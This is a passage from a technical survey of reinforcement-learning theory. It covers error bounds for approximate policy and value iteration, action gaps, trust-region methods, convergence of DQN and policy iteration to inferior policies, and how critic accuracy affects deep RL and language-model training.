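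Munos also showed that the guarantee improves if value iteration converges. The factor falls from $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ to $2/(1-\gamma)$, much as it does for policy iteration that settles on one policy. The error in this bound is the Bellman error of the final estimate, and the concentrability coefficient has slightly different weights. The coefficient disappears if half the training weight follows the states that the final greedy policy visits and half follows the states that an optimal policy visits. The first half is easy to sample, but the second requires already knowing an optimal policy, so Munos suggested a fairly uniform distribution in its place.

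Kakade and Langford's guarantee also depends only on the states that an optimal policy visits, whereas $C$ covers every sequence of policies. Suppose that in the last problem of the table an optimal policy only shuffles the states. The largest ratio between its visits and a uniform restart distribution is then 1, although $C$ is a million. Conservative policy iteration can therefore have a far better guarantee for its final policy, but it needs many small steps to get there. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares the bounds for the two algorithms and several related ones.

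### Errors in later rounds

The bounds above use the largest error in any round. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) showed that an error made $j$ rounds before the end has a weight proportional to $\gamma^j$, so later errors count more. At $\gamma=0.9$, an error 22 rounds before the end has about a tenth of the weight of one in the last round. At $\gamma=0.99$, it takes about 230 rounds for the weight to fall that far.

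They concluded that one should spend more effort on later rounds, for example by collecting more samples or using a more powerful function class. They tested this on a chain of 100 states, storing $Q$ in a table and drawing a fresh sample every 20 rounds. One version kept the sample size fixed and the other increased it over time, with almost the same total number of samples. The growing samples gave clearly more accurate $Q$ values. The experiment measured accuracy and not the return of the greedy policy, so it supports the analysis of how errors spread but provides little evidence about how policies change.

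The result implies that the effect of a fit early in training soon fades, whether the fit was good or bad. If the fit gets worse for ranking actions in the last few rounds, nothing learned earlier makes up for it, and the policy can degrade.

Farahmand and colleagues also replaced the largest ratio of visits to training data with a root-mean-square ratio. If an agent ends up in one state out of $N$ and the training data are uniform, the largest ratio is $N$, but the root-mean-square ratio is only $\sqrt N$, because just one state has a ratio above zero. The number of states then enters the bound as $N^{1/4}$ instead of $N^{1/2}$, so with a million states the factor drops from 1,000 to about 32. A state with a huge ratio adds little to the bound if it is rare enough in the data. Like the older coefficients, these are hard to compute in general problems, so they are mostly used to explain results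 afterwards.

### A bad policy in a different state each time

All the bounds for value iteration share the factor $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ as long as the estimate has not converged. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis gave an example in which policy iteration reaches this loss. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, proved that value iteration reaches it on the same example.

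The states form a row numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent can never leave state 1, which pays nothing. In any other state $i$ it can move to state $i-1$ for free, or stay at a cost of $2\varepsilon(\gamma-\gamma^i)/(1-\gamma)$. It is optimal always to move, and all optimal values are 0. The estimate starts out exact, and then the errors build up:

1. In round $k$, the fit is $\varepsilon$ too low in state $k$ and $\varepsilon$ too high in state $k+1$.
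2. The next Bellman update carries both errors one state further along the row and multiplies them by $\gamma$.
3. The next fit adds new errors of the same signs in the same places, so the two errors grow towards $-\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ and $+\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
4. After round $k$, staying in state $k+1$ looks exactly as good as moving. If the greedy policy breaks this tie the wrong way, it stays there for ever.

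With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, staying costs nearly 1.8 per step in states far along the row, and the total loss approaches 18, or $180\varepsilon$.

Each greedy policy makes its mistake in a different state. The policy from one round earlier moves on from state $k+1$ but would get stuck in state $k$. If the agent starts in state $k+1$ and runs through the policies from newest to oldest, it stays for one step, incurs a penalty of about 1.8, then moves at every step until it reaches state 1. Its loss is a tenth of what it would be if it followed the newest policy throughout.

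The example shows why cycling through recent greedy policies lowers the bound. Scherrer and Lesner proved that if the loop includes every policy that value iteration has produced, the eventual loss is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This changes only the output of value iteration. Policy iteration, by contrast, has to evaluate the whole loop in each round, and a version that loops over every policy so far can lose the guarantee of steady improvement even when all the fits are exact.

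### The action gap

Concentrability concerns which states the agent visits. Whether an error in one of those states does harm also depends on the action gap, the difference in true value between the best action and the next best. Let $\varepsilon$ be the maximum error of $\hat Q$ as an estimate of $Q^*$. Two errors of at most $\varepsilon$ can reverse a comparison only if the true values differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the greedy policy takes the best action in every state where $\varepsilon$ is below half the action gap. If this holds everywhere, the greedy policy is optimal despite the remaining errors. In the middle of the five-cell corridor described at the start, the estimates may be off by 0.085 at $\gamma=0.9$ but only by about 0.01 at $\gamma=0.99$. In Baxter and Bartlett's problem, the gap at $\gamma=3/5$ is 0.2 in both states, and the best fit misses the state values by 1.

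In large problems some states always have tiny gaps. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, started from the observation that agents often perform nearly optimally while their value estimates are still far from the true values. He assumed that close decisions are rare. Specifically, the states with a gap between 0 and $t$ have a total probability of at most a constant times $t^\zeta$, where a larger $\zeta$ means fewer close decisions. The argument then has three parts:

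1. An error of $\varepsilon$ can lead to a wrong choice only where the gap is at most $2\varepsilon$.
2. These states have a total probability of at most a constant times $\varepsilon^\zeta$.
3. A wrong choice in one of them costs at most $2\varepsilon$.

The expected loss is therefore at most of order $\varepsilon^{1+\zeta}$. With $\zeta=0$ the bound shrinks in proportion to the error, which is the old rate. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $\zeta=1$. An error of 0.01 then affects at most 2% of the states, and the loss in each is at most 0.02, so the average loss per step is at most 0.0004. Halving the error cuts this bound to a quarter.

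By the performance difference lemma, the greedy policy's loss relative to the optimal policy is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average value lost by its choices, taken over the states that the greedy policy visits. If its mistakes lead it into a region full of close decisions, the rate no longer follows from how rare such decisions are elsewhere. Even with a faster rate, the loss need not fall steadily. Under a bound of order $\varepsilon^2$, the policy can still get worse while the error shrinks, but the bound shrinks much faster than one of order $\varepsilon$.

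Another approach is to widen the gap. Marc Bellemare and colleagues, in *Increasing the Action Gap* (2016), studied changes to the Bellman update that preserve the optimal policy and increase the differences between the best action and the rest. One of them, advantage learning, descends from Baird's work. After each ordinary update it subtracts

$$\beta\,\big(\max_b \hat Q(s,b) - \hat Q(s,a)\big)$$

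from the new estimate of $Q(s,a)$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. The best action loses nothing. An action with a true gap of $g$ falls further behind in each round until its estimated gap is $g/(1-\beta)$. With $\beta=0.9$, the corridor's gap of 0.020 at $\gamma=0.99$ grows to 0.20.

The wider gap does not always make a greedy choice safer, because errors accumulate over the rounds as the gap does. Suppose the next states' values are exact and the fit adds an error $e$ to the gap in each round. If the errors are independent from round to round, their standard deviation grows by a factor of about 2.3 while the gap grows tenfold, so the right action wins more often. If the fit makes the same error every round, as a restricted function class may do, the estimated gap settles at $(g+e)/(1-\beta)$. This has the same sign as $g+e$, so an error that would reverse the ranking with the original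 gap still reverses it with the wider one.

### From small mixtures to trust regions

Conservative policy iteration was awkward to use with neural networks because it required storing every greedy policy in the mixture. In 2015 John Schulman and colleagues introduced trust region policy optimization, or TRPO, which applies the same idea to a single network. They measured the change in policy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, instead of the mixing probability $\alpha$. Their bound has the same two parts as Kakade and Langford's. The gain is at least the new policy's advantage, averaged over the states the old policy visits and multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, minus a penalty proportional to the largest divergence in any state.

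The step sizes this bound allows are too small in practice, as in the example with H and L. TRPO therefore maximizes the estimated advantage under a fixed limit on the divergence. It limits the average divergence over visited states because nobody can check the maximum over every state. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in 2017, uses a simpler rule that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion.

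The difference between average and maximum divergence matters in the example. Suppose the new policy leaves H only 1% of the time but always remains in L. The average divergence over the states the old policy visits is small, because it never visits L. The return still falls from 10 to about 9.27. Mixing in 1% of the greedy policy in both states would have raised it to about 10.01.

In *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) trace TRPO and PPO back to conservative policy iteration and argue that its guarantees often fail once a function class restricts the value estimates. In their inventory-control simulations, a version of conservative policy iteration using fitted values often estimated its own return very closely, but this did not lead to better policies. They propose Reliable Policy Iteration, which fits the values under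 a different rule.

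## 2018 to 2026: convergence to the worst policy, and proposed remedies

Smaller policy steps limit the damage of one bad update, but they do not determine where training ends. In Baxter and Bartlett's two-state problem, policy iteration ends at the worst policy, but the function class cannot fit any policy's values exactly. Later work found the same outcome when the class can fit every policy's values exactly in the states that policy visits.

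### Delusional bias

The targets in Q-learning assume that the agent will take the highest-rated action in the next state. An agent with a table can always do so, but with a restricted function class there may be no greedy policy that takes both that action and the one before it. *Non-delusional Q-learning and value-iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) calls the resulting error delusional bias.

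Suppose each greedy policy in a class must take the same action in state A as in state B. Moving right in A leads to B, where moving left earns 10 and moving right earns nothing. Q-learning includes the discounted 10 in its value for moving right in A, because left has the higher value in B. But an agent that moves right in A also moves right in B, so it never earns the 10.

*ConQUR* (2020), a paper on reducing bias in deep Q-learning, repeats the main example of Lu and colleagues, which has a linear function class and four states. The best greedy policy in the class takes action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 4, and is worth 0.5. For a range of rewards and discount factors, Q-learning must instead converge to a compromise that takes action 1 in both states and is worth 0.3. This happens because any update that raises the estimate for action 2 in state 2 lowers the estimate for action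 2 in state 3, the next state, and so weakens the reason for the update.

Lu and colleagues proposed storing, with each value, the set of parameter settings under which the actions used to compute that value are greedy. Their algorithm combines values only if their sets overlap. Storing these sets is impractical for large networks, so *ConQUR* instead uses a penalty that discourages inconsistent targets.

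### The same returns in a different order

Young and Sutton argued that a similar problem arises without bootstrapping, the practice of building targets from the learner's own estimates. They used three problems with the same layout as their oscillating example. The left path runs through B and D, and the right path runs through C and E. B and E share the estimate $x$, C and D share the estimate $y$, and the agent goes left if $x$ exceeds $y$. In all three problems, going right is worth 2 and going left is worth 0. The problems differ only in the order of the rewards along each path.

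| Problem | Rewards on leaving B, then D | Rewards on leaving C, then E | Best fit $(x, y)$ if the agent goes left | Best fit $(x, y)$ if the agent goes right | Approximate policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | −1, 1 | −1, 3 | (0, 1): switch to right | (3, 2): switch to left | never settles |
| Two end points | 1, −1 | 3, −1 | (0, −1): stay left | (−1, 2): stay right | keeps its first greedy policy |
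| Worst case | 1, −1 | −1, 3 | (0, −1): stay left | (3, 2): switch to left | always ends left |

A short calculation shows why the order matters. Suppose the agent goes right with probability $\rho$.

1. The best fit averages the true values of the states that share an estimate, so $x = (1-\rho)V(B) + \rho V(E)$ and $y = (1-\rho)V(D) + \rho V(C)$.
2. $V(B) - V(D)$ is the reward on leaving B, and $V(C) - V(E)$ is the reward on leaving C.
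3. Therefore $x - y = (1-\rho)\,r_B - \rho\, r_C$, where $r_B$ and $r_C$ are those two rewards.

The last reward on each path has dropped out, although it helps determine which path is better. In the worst-case problem, $x - y$ is 1 for every $\rho$, so the agent goes left after one round, whatever its starting policy. Raising the last reward on the right from 3 to 1,003 would make going right worth 1,002, but the agent would still go left, so the loss has no upper limit.

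This is a purer case of policy degradation than the two-state problem. Suppose the estimates start at $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, so the greedy agent goes right and earns 2. Training on the right-hand path reduces the mean-squared error over C and E from 5 to 0. If the estimates move in a straight line, the greedy choice switches to left when both reach 1.5 and the error is 1.25. After training, the estimates are exact in every state the agent visited, but the greedy policy earns 0. The next fit, to the left-hand path, is also exact, and the greedy choice stays left. The value error measured on-policy would be zero after both fits.

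### Value iteration, Q-learning and small networks

Young and Sutton extended the result to approximate value iteration, with each fit weighted by the greedy policy's distribution. If exactly one parameter setting gives zero on-policy error for each deterministic policy, then every fixed point of approximate policy iteration is also a fixed point of approximate value iteration. At such a point the estimates equal the true values wherever the policy goes, and the policy is greedy, so a Bellman optimality update changes nothing there. For linear classes the converse holds, because on-policy value iteration with a fixed policy has only one fixed point. Approximate value iteration therefore has no fixed point in the oscillating problem, two in the problem with two end points, and one in the worst case, at the inferior policy.

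They also ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods, 30 times each per problem. One critic learned from full returns and the other by TD(0). In the worst-case problem, all three algorithms consistently ended at the worse policy. Q-learning at first moved towards the better policy, but its performance dropped suddenly as its value estimates improved. In the oscillating problem, Q-learning kept switching, while both actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture of left and right.

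REINFORCE, which uses no critic, does not have this problem. It follows the gradient of the return itself, so the best policy in the class is always a stationary point of its updates.

Because sharing one number between two states may look artificial, Young and Sutton repeated the test with DQN (deep Q-network). DQN trains a neural network by Q-learning on random samples from a memory of recent experience, and computes its targets with an older copy of the network. The network's input for each state was a random number from that state's interval. A network with two hidden units could fit the values along either path, but only by giving B and E, or C and D, nearly the same value.

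With four hidden units, DQN reached good performance on all three problems, though very slowly on the worst-case problem. With two hidden units, 23 of 30 runs on the worst-case problem ended at the inferior policy, and the other seven kept switching between policies. On the problem with two end points, many runs first approached the inferior policy, but every run eventually found the better one. DQN can therefore escape some policies where policy iteration gets stuck.

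Two extra hidden units fixed the problem here, as one extra unit did in Anderson's task. How much the problem matters in practice therefore depends on whether networks are large enough for their tasks. An Atari game takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while some agents that play it use more than 4,000 kilobytes of parameters. Young and Sutton expect environments to become larger than the agents as agents act in richer worlds. They think even a large network might show similar effects, because training never completes the fit, but their experiments do not test this.

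### DQN and the borders between greedy regions

In most of these examples, each policy has a unique best fit, but states that need different estimates have to share them. Gopalan and Thoppe (2026) showed in *Does DQN Learn?*, the published version of their work on greedy regions, that similar failures occur even when the function class contains the optimal $Q$ function.

To explain this, they studied linear DQN, which keeps the memory and the older copy of the weights but replaces the network with a linear function. In their two-state problem, the four deterministic policies have values of 2.58, 0.39, −1.34 and −2.38 from the first state, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The three runs described earlier all started at the best policy. One ended there, one ended at the second-best, and one switched endlessly between the two worst.

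Within a greedy region, the agent's behaviour doesn't change, so the average update pulls the weights towards one fixed point, which Gopalan and Thoppe call a landmark. What happens depends on where the landmarks lie:

- The landmark of the best policy lies in its own region, at the true $Q$ function, so weights that stay in that region converge to it.
- The landmark of the policy worth 0.39 also lies in its own region, which makes it a trap.
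- The landmarks of the two worst policies lie in each other's regions. The weights cross the border, turn back, and slide along it to a point where the opposing pulls cancel. There the pull into the worst policy's region is about eight times as strong as the pull out of it, so the worst policy is greedy roughly nine-tenths of the time.

All three runs could start from the same weights because random sampling can move them across a border before the pull of the best landmark takes hold.

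Ordinary differential equations are the usual tool for studying the average path of a learning algorithm, but they cannot describe the third case. Suppose a number falls at rate 1 when it is positive and rises at rate 1 otherwise. With shrinking steps it converges to 0, but the equation has no solution that stays at 0, because the rate there is 1. A differential inclusion allows a set of rates at each point. If that set at 0 contains every rate from −1 to 1, the number can stay there, because zero is one of the allowed rates. Gopalan and Thoppe likewise allow all weighted averages of the neighbouring regions' updates at every border between greedy regions.

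They proved that the weights of linear DQN either grow without bound or converge to a set within which the inclusion's solutions can stay forever. The proof assumes linearly independent features, shrinking step sizes, sampling from each policy's long-run state distribution, and a copy of the weights that updates faster than the weights. It also assumes that each policy, including its occasional random actions, keeps visiting every state. The proof covers SARSA as well.

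The theorem describes where training can end but does not guarantee that the end point is good. The size of the replay memory, the update rate of the target network and the step sizes do not appear in the differential inclusion, so tuning them may change how often a run falls into a trap but cannot remove the trap. When the $Q$ function is stored in a table, the maximum error shrinks along every solution whichever policy is greedy, so training can end only at the optimal $Q$ function.

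In another two-state problem, with $\gamma = 0.75$, linear DQN has only one end point, which corresponds to the worst of the four policies. Starting from the first state, the worst policy has a value of about −4.36, compared with about −0.34 for the best. For some weights, the greedy policy is the best one, but linear DQN moves away from those weights.

### Unequal updates in a table

Some algorithms can settle on a suboptimal policy even when they store values in a table. Monte Carlo optimistic policy iteration plays an episode with the greedy policy, moves table entries towards the observed returns, and switches to the new greedy policy before it has finished evaluating the old one. Whether it converges to an optimal policy has been an open question since the 1990s. Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026), in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration*, report experiments in which it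 settles at a suboptimal point because it updates the greedy actions much less often than the others.

Suppose the greedy action in a state has an estimate of 10 and a true value of 5 under the current policy, and a worse action has an estimate of 9 and a true value of 4. If the algorithm updates both equally often, the estimates fall together and keep their order. If it updates the greedy action more often, that action's estimate drops below the other's and the agent switches to the worse action. The policy has got worse as the estimate became more accurate, even though the table can represent the true values exactly.

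Updating all actions within a state equally often prevents the policy from getting worse, on average. The estimated gap between two actions then moves straight towards the true gap, so the policy switches actions only if the new action really is better. By the policy improvement theorem, each switch improves the policy. Oliviers and Vinnicombe proved that the algorithm converges to the optimal values with probability 1 under this condition, even if some states get far more updates than others. The proof requires that values are stored in a table, that step sizes shrink, and that each episode updates only the state and action it started from. Previous results for general problems required equal updates across all states as well, or a discount factor below 1/2.

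A designer can meet this condition by choosing the first action of each episode at random, which is easy in a simulator. The result does not extend to function classes that share estimates between states, where equal updates would not prevent the worst case above.

### Reliable Policy Iteration

Eshwar and colleagues changed what the fit aims for. The proof of the policy improvement theorem uses the fact that a lookahead with the current policy leaves the exact values unchanged. But the proof still gives a useful result if the lookahead only never lowers the estimate. Reliable Policy Iteration imposes this condition on each fit:

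1. Start with a policy and an estimate $f_0$ of its $Q$ values that a one-step lookahead with the policy does not lower anywhere. If the class contains a constant, subtracting a large enough number from any estimate achieves this.
2. Consider all functions in the class that are nowhere below the current estimate and that a lookahead with the current policy does not lower anywhere. Choose the one farthest from the current estimate.
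3. Switch to the greedy policy for the new estimate and go back to step 2.

A function that meets the condition in step 2 can't exceed the policy's true values, because repeated lookaheads only raise it and they converge to the true values. It is also a lower bound on the new greedy policy's true values, because that policy's lookahead is at least as high as the old one's. The estimates therefore never fall and never exceed the current policy's true values. They converge, and the final policy's loss is at most the largest change that one more Bellman optimality update would make, divided by $1-\gamma$. This holds for any closed function class, linear or not. With a table, the method is ordinary policy iteration.

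The guarantee covers only the lower bound, and Eshwar and colleagues acknowledge that a policy's true values can fall as long as they stay above the estimate. In the worst-case problem with $\gamma = 0.9$, going right is worth 1.53 and going left 0.09. A shared estimate can't exceed the lowest lookahead among its states, so step 2 gives C and D an estimate of −1 because of D, and B and E an estimate of 0.1 because of B. With these estimates, the greedy agent goes left. If the algorithm starts with the policy that goes right, the return falls from 1.53 to 0.09 in one round and stays there. Reliable Policy Iteration therefore prevents endless decline but can still converge to the worst policy.

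Its results in simulation were better than this example suggests. In an inventory problem with 2,500 state-action pairs and 75 random features, it learned faster than three other forms of policy iteration and reached a higher average final return. It also had the best average on a chain of 50 states, only two of which gave a reward. That comparison used the best of ten random feature sets for each algorithm, so it reflects favourable features.

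A version for neural networks adds a penalty to the critic's loss when an estimate exceeds its target. Eshwar and colleagues compared it with DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on five simulated robots. Average final returns on three of them, over five runs each, were:

| Robot | DDPG | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 565 | 632 |
| Walker2d | 200 | 320 |
| Ant | 183 | 208 |

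The difference on Ant is well within the variation between runs, and all these returns are low, since strong agents reach several thousand on these tasks. The neural version also loses the guarantee, because it checks sampled transitions instead of all states, has a target of satisfying the condition only 75% of the time, and drops the requirement that estimates never fall.

A conservative variant mixes in only part of the greedy policy, as Kakade and Langford did, and Eshwar and colleagues proved a stronger result for it. Their bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ over $k$ rounds, down to a limit of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The proof requires that the class always contains a valid estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true values everywhere, and that every policy along the way spends at least a share $\Delta$ of its time on each state-action pair that an optimal policy uses.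 These are a maximum-error condition and a coverage condition, the same kinds of assumptions that earlier guarantees needed. The constants are also large. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of at most 1, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, the bound's limit is about 1,700, although no policy can lose more than 10.

### Improvement steps for noisy estimates

Another option is to keep the usual fit and trust it less. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, treat the choice of the next policy as a decision under uncertainty. With noisy evaluation, the improvement step should depend on how uncertain each estimate is. They start from the current policy, treat large departures from it as unlikely to be right, and arrive at

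$$\pi'(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2(s,a)}\,\hat A(s,a)\Big).$$

Here $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its error, $\tau^2$ is the expected variance of the true advantages, and $\beta$ sets how close the new policy stays to the old one. With $\tau^2 = 1$, an estimated advantage of 1 with an error variance of 3 counts as 0.25, while an estimated advantage of 0.5 with an error variance of 0.25 counts as 0.4. The update therefore favours the action with the smaller but more certain advantage.

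Oren and colleagues proved that repeating this step converges to an optimal policy in a dynamic-programming setting. They also proved that the step is optimal for the objective they derived, which involves approximations such as treating the errors in different actions' advantages as independent. In experiments, the step improved average performance in 9×9 Go and chess with a version of AlphaZero, in ten simulated control tasks, and in four tasks where the agent learned from a fixed dataset.

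The derivation assumes that evaluation errors are unbiased and so average out to zero. That is reasonable for errors from limited simulation, and the errors in the Go and chess experiments roughly fit the model. The errors in the worst-case problem are different. When the agent has learned only from the right-hand path, its estimate for B is 3, although B's true value is 0 and there is no noise. Because the variance is zero, the formula does not shrink the advantage of going left. The limit on each step slows the change, but the same error recurs in every round, so the policy still moves towards the inferior path.

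## 2016 to 2026: does critic accuracy matter in deep networks and language models?

In video games and mathematics problems, as in backgammon, researchers have to estimate the true values by simulation. This takes a lot of computation, and many studies report only how well a critic fits its training targets. Other studies measured the critic's accuracy against the simulated values, its ranking of options, or its estimates of local differences. A critic ranks two options correctly if it gives the better one the higher estimate. Local differences are the changes in value from one step of an episode to the next, which determine how much credit each action gets.

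### Overestimation in deep Q-learning

The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, which pushes up the targets in Q-learning. If two actions are both worth 10 and their estimates are 11 and 9, the errors average to zero but the maximum is 1 too high. Updates toward these targets then spread the error to the estimates for earlier states.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, pointed out that overestimation does not hurt the policy if it is the same for every action. But if true values of 10 and 9.5 turn into estimates of 10 and 11, the agent picks the wrong action. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose the next action and an older copy of it to evaluate that action, so one network's error inflates the target less often.

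"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" (2016) tested Double DQN on 49 Atari games. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the value estimates of ordinary DQN became extremely large, and its scores dropped when they started to grow. Double DQN reduced the overestimation and raised the median score across the games from about 93% to about 115% of human level. These results suggest that accuracy matters, but they are not cases of policy degradation, because the value error grew as the scores fell.

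*Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) describes overestimation as routine in value estimates, including those of critics that also learn from gradients. The usual way to reduce it comes from TD3, a 2018 algorithm that trains two critics and builds its targets from the lower estimate. Debes and Tuytelaars draw samples of possible returns from two critics and discard the highest before forming a target. Both methods lower the targets without checking whether the critic ranks the actions correctly.

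### Bellman error as a proxy

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that Bellman error, the gap between a value estimate and its one-step target, is a poor substitute for value error.

Bellman error can be a poor measure of value accuracy because errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation can cancel. If every estimate is 100 too high and $\gamma=0.99$, every target is 99 too high, so the Bellman error is only 1. If the estimates are alternately 1 too high and 1 too low along a path, the Bellman error is 1.99. The second set's value errors are a hundred times smaller, but its Bellman error is about twice as large. The shared error of 100 does not change a greedy agent's choices, while the alternating errors may, so in this example Bellman error is the better guide to the policy.

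The other reason is missing data. If a data set contains a step into some state but no step out of it, one can set the estimate for that state to 1,000, raise the estimate for the step before it to match, and still have zero Bellman error on the data. Rawat now includes a worked example, about when to replace an engine, in which the Bellman error is zero but the value error is large.

### Policy churn

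Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that in typical deep agents, such as DQN on Atari games, a handful of updates changes the greedy action in a large fraction of states. An update on one batch of states also shifts the network's estimates for other states, and where the top two actions are almost tied, a small shift can swap them. Most of these swaps probably do little harm, since the agents still learn. Schaul and colleagues suggested that churn even helps by making the agent try different actions, and that deliberate random exploration matters less than people had assumed.

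Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn*, emphasised the harm from churn. They described a cycle in which unintended changes in the values and in the policy reinforce each other, and reported that penalising these changes improved learning in several kinds of algorithm. Both accounts may be right for different tasks, because a penalty that steadies the policy also removes some exploration.

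### Critics for simulated robots

Bad critics can hurt actor-critic methods too, even though these methods do not act greedily on their critics. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) examined the critics that TRPO and PPO learn on simulated robots. The critics fit their regression targets well but did not match the true values. Using them as baselines made the gradient estimates less noisy than using no baseline, but the true values would have reduced the noise far more.

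In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) tested whether more critic training is enough to improve a policy. The plain policy gradient updates its actor and critic once per batch of data. They raised only the number of critic updates and ran each version with five random seeds. At 50 or more critic updates per batch, the method matched PPO on three simulated robots and beat it on the two most complex, Ant and Humanoid. The gap between predicted and actual returns shrank to around zero.

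They attribute the need for extra updates to how chaotic these robots are. A small change in the policy can change its return abruptly, while the critic's output changes smoothly with its weights, so the critic needs many updates to keep up.

This is good evidence that critic training matters, but it does not show that accuracy is the reason. Extra updates can also improve the ranking of value estimates and the local differences between them, and the study measured value error only at the start of episodes. PPO's weak results on Ant and Humanoid were also partly due to its training settings, since it did significantly better on those tasks with larger minibatches and fewer passes over the data. Wang, Zhang and Gao limit their conclusion to continuous control.

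In some algorithms for continuous actions, such as DDPG, the actor adjusts its action in the direction that increases the critic's estimate, so the update depends on the estimate's slope rather than its value. Debes and Tuytelaars, extending a 2020 result by D'Oro and Jaskowski, proved that the error in the policy gradient is at most a constant times $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average error in the critic's slopes. If the critic's error is $0.01\sin(1000a)$, where $a$ is the action, its estimate is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by 10.

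### One critic for several environments

A critic can fit its targets as well as possible and still push the policy the wrong way. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that train on many versions of a task at once. In its smallest example, an easy and a hard version are equally likely and look the same to the critic. In the easy version, the right action earns 1 and the wrong action earns 0.9. In the hard version, they earn 0.2 and 0.

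When the agent almost always takes the right action, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, 0.6. A wrong action in the easy version then scores 0.3 above the prediction, so training reinforces it. The right action in the hard version scores 0.4 below the prediction, so training discourages it.

These errors cancel in the average gradient, as they do for any baseline. Liu and colleagues proved that, for problems of this kind, the policy still converges to the right action at any fixed learning rate. The critic affects how the policy gets there. If it estimates a separate value for each environment, every update after some point makes the right action more likely. If it uses one value for all environments, and the right action's reward differs between them, updates that make that action less likely never stop occurring.

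They then gave the critic, but not the actor, a label for the current environment. On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, the return on unseen terrain rose from 90.7 to 155.6 with one design and 190.4 with another. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, the second design raised the average return on unseen levels by 40.8%. Five games account for about 70% of that gain, and this design did slightly worse than the shared critic in two games.

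A shared critic with about five times as many parameters still plateaued on BipedalWalker, so a larger network does not solve the problem. The shared critic is as accurate as its inputs allow, but its estimate is off by 0.4 from the true value in both versions of the small example. The study therefore also supports the view that critic accuracy matters, provided accuracy is measured against each environment's own values.

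### A critic that prefers the failed treatment

Dimitrov and Spigler (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*, describe a critic that ranks actions badly. Their agent sets the drug dose for a simulated tumour, and a cure means keeping the tumour below 5% of its maximum size for 200 consecutive days. They built a controller from optimal-control theory and trained a network to copy it. The network cured the simulated patient in all 30 test runs.

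They then continued training the copy with soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains the actor to take actions that the critic values highly. The cure rate fell from 100% to 0% within 1,000 updates in all 15 runs, which covered five settings of the exploration bonus. Afterwards, the critic assigned a higher value to the failed policy's dose than to the curative dose in 96% of the states along a successful course of treatment.

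The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because SAC trains the actor to choose actions the critic rates highly, so a critic will usually rate its own actor's choices higher. The critic also estimates a dose's value assuming the failed policy chooses every later dose, and a single curative dose may in fact be worth little under that policy. Copying the controller trained only the actor, so the policy may have collapsed before the critic had learned much. Dimitrov and Spigler write that the result is consistent with critic-driven drift but does not prove it.

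### Value networks in language models

When reinforcement learning trains a language model to solve problems, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. PPO's critic is typically a copy of the language model that outputs a single number. Many developers now prefer methods without a critic, such as GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each against the group's average, and gives every token in an answer the same credit.

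A language model can restart from any partial solution, so researchers can check a critic's estimate by sampling many endings from that point. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, checked PPO's critic this way, with 256 endings per reasoning step. The critic was well trained by the standard measure, with an explained variance (the share of the variation in returns that the critic accounts for) between 0.7 and 0.9. But at most about 65% of its estimates were within 0.05 of the true value. Among five next steps sampled from the same point, the critic picked the best one about as often as chance for most of training.

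A critic can explain most of the variance in value and still rank steps no better than chance, because most of that variance is between problems. Suppose half the problems have a 90% chance of success and half have 10%, and each reasoning step moves the chance up or down by 5 points. A critic that only distinguishes easy problems from hard ones accounts for 98% of the variance in the true values, but gives no information about which step to take. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' data, most steps barely changed the chance of success, so a critic would have to detect small differences.

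VinePPO replaces the critic with the average result of a few sampled endings, nine by default, and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. It was more accurate than PPO on two sets of mathematics problems with both models tested. It matched PPO's best score in 9 times fewer training steps with the smaller model and 2.8 times fewer with the larger one, and took less time overall despite the extra sampling. Since only the value estimates differ, this is strong evidence that better ones can help. But sampled endings improve the estimates' accuracy, ranking and local differences together, so the result doesn't show which of these improvements helped.

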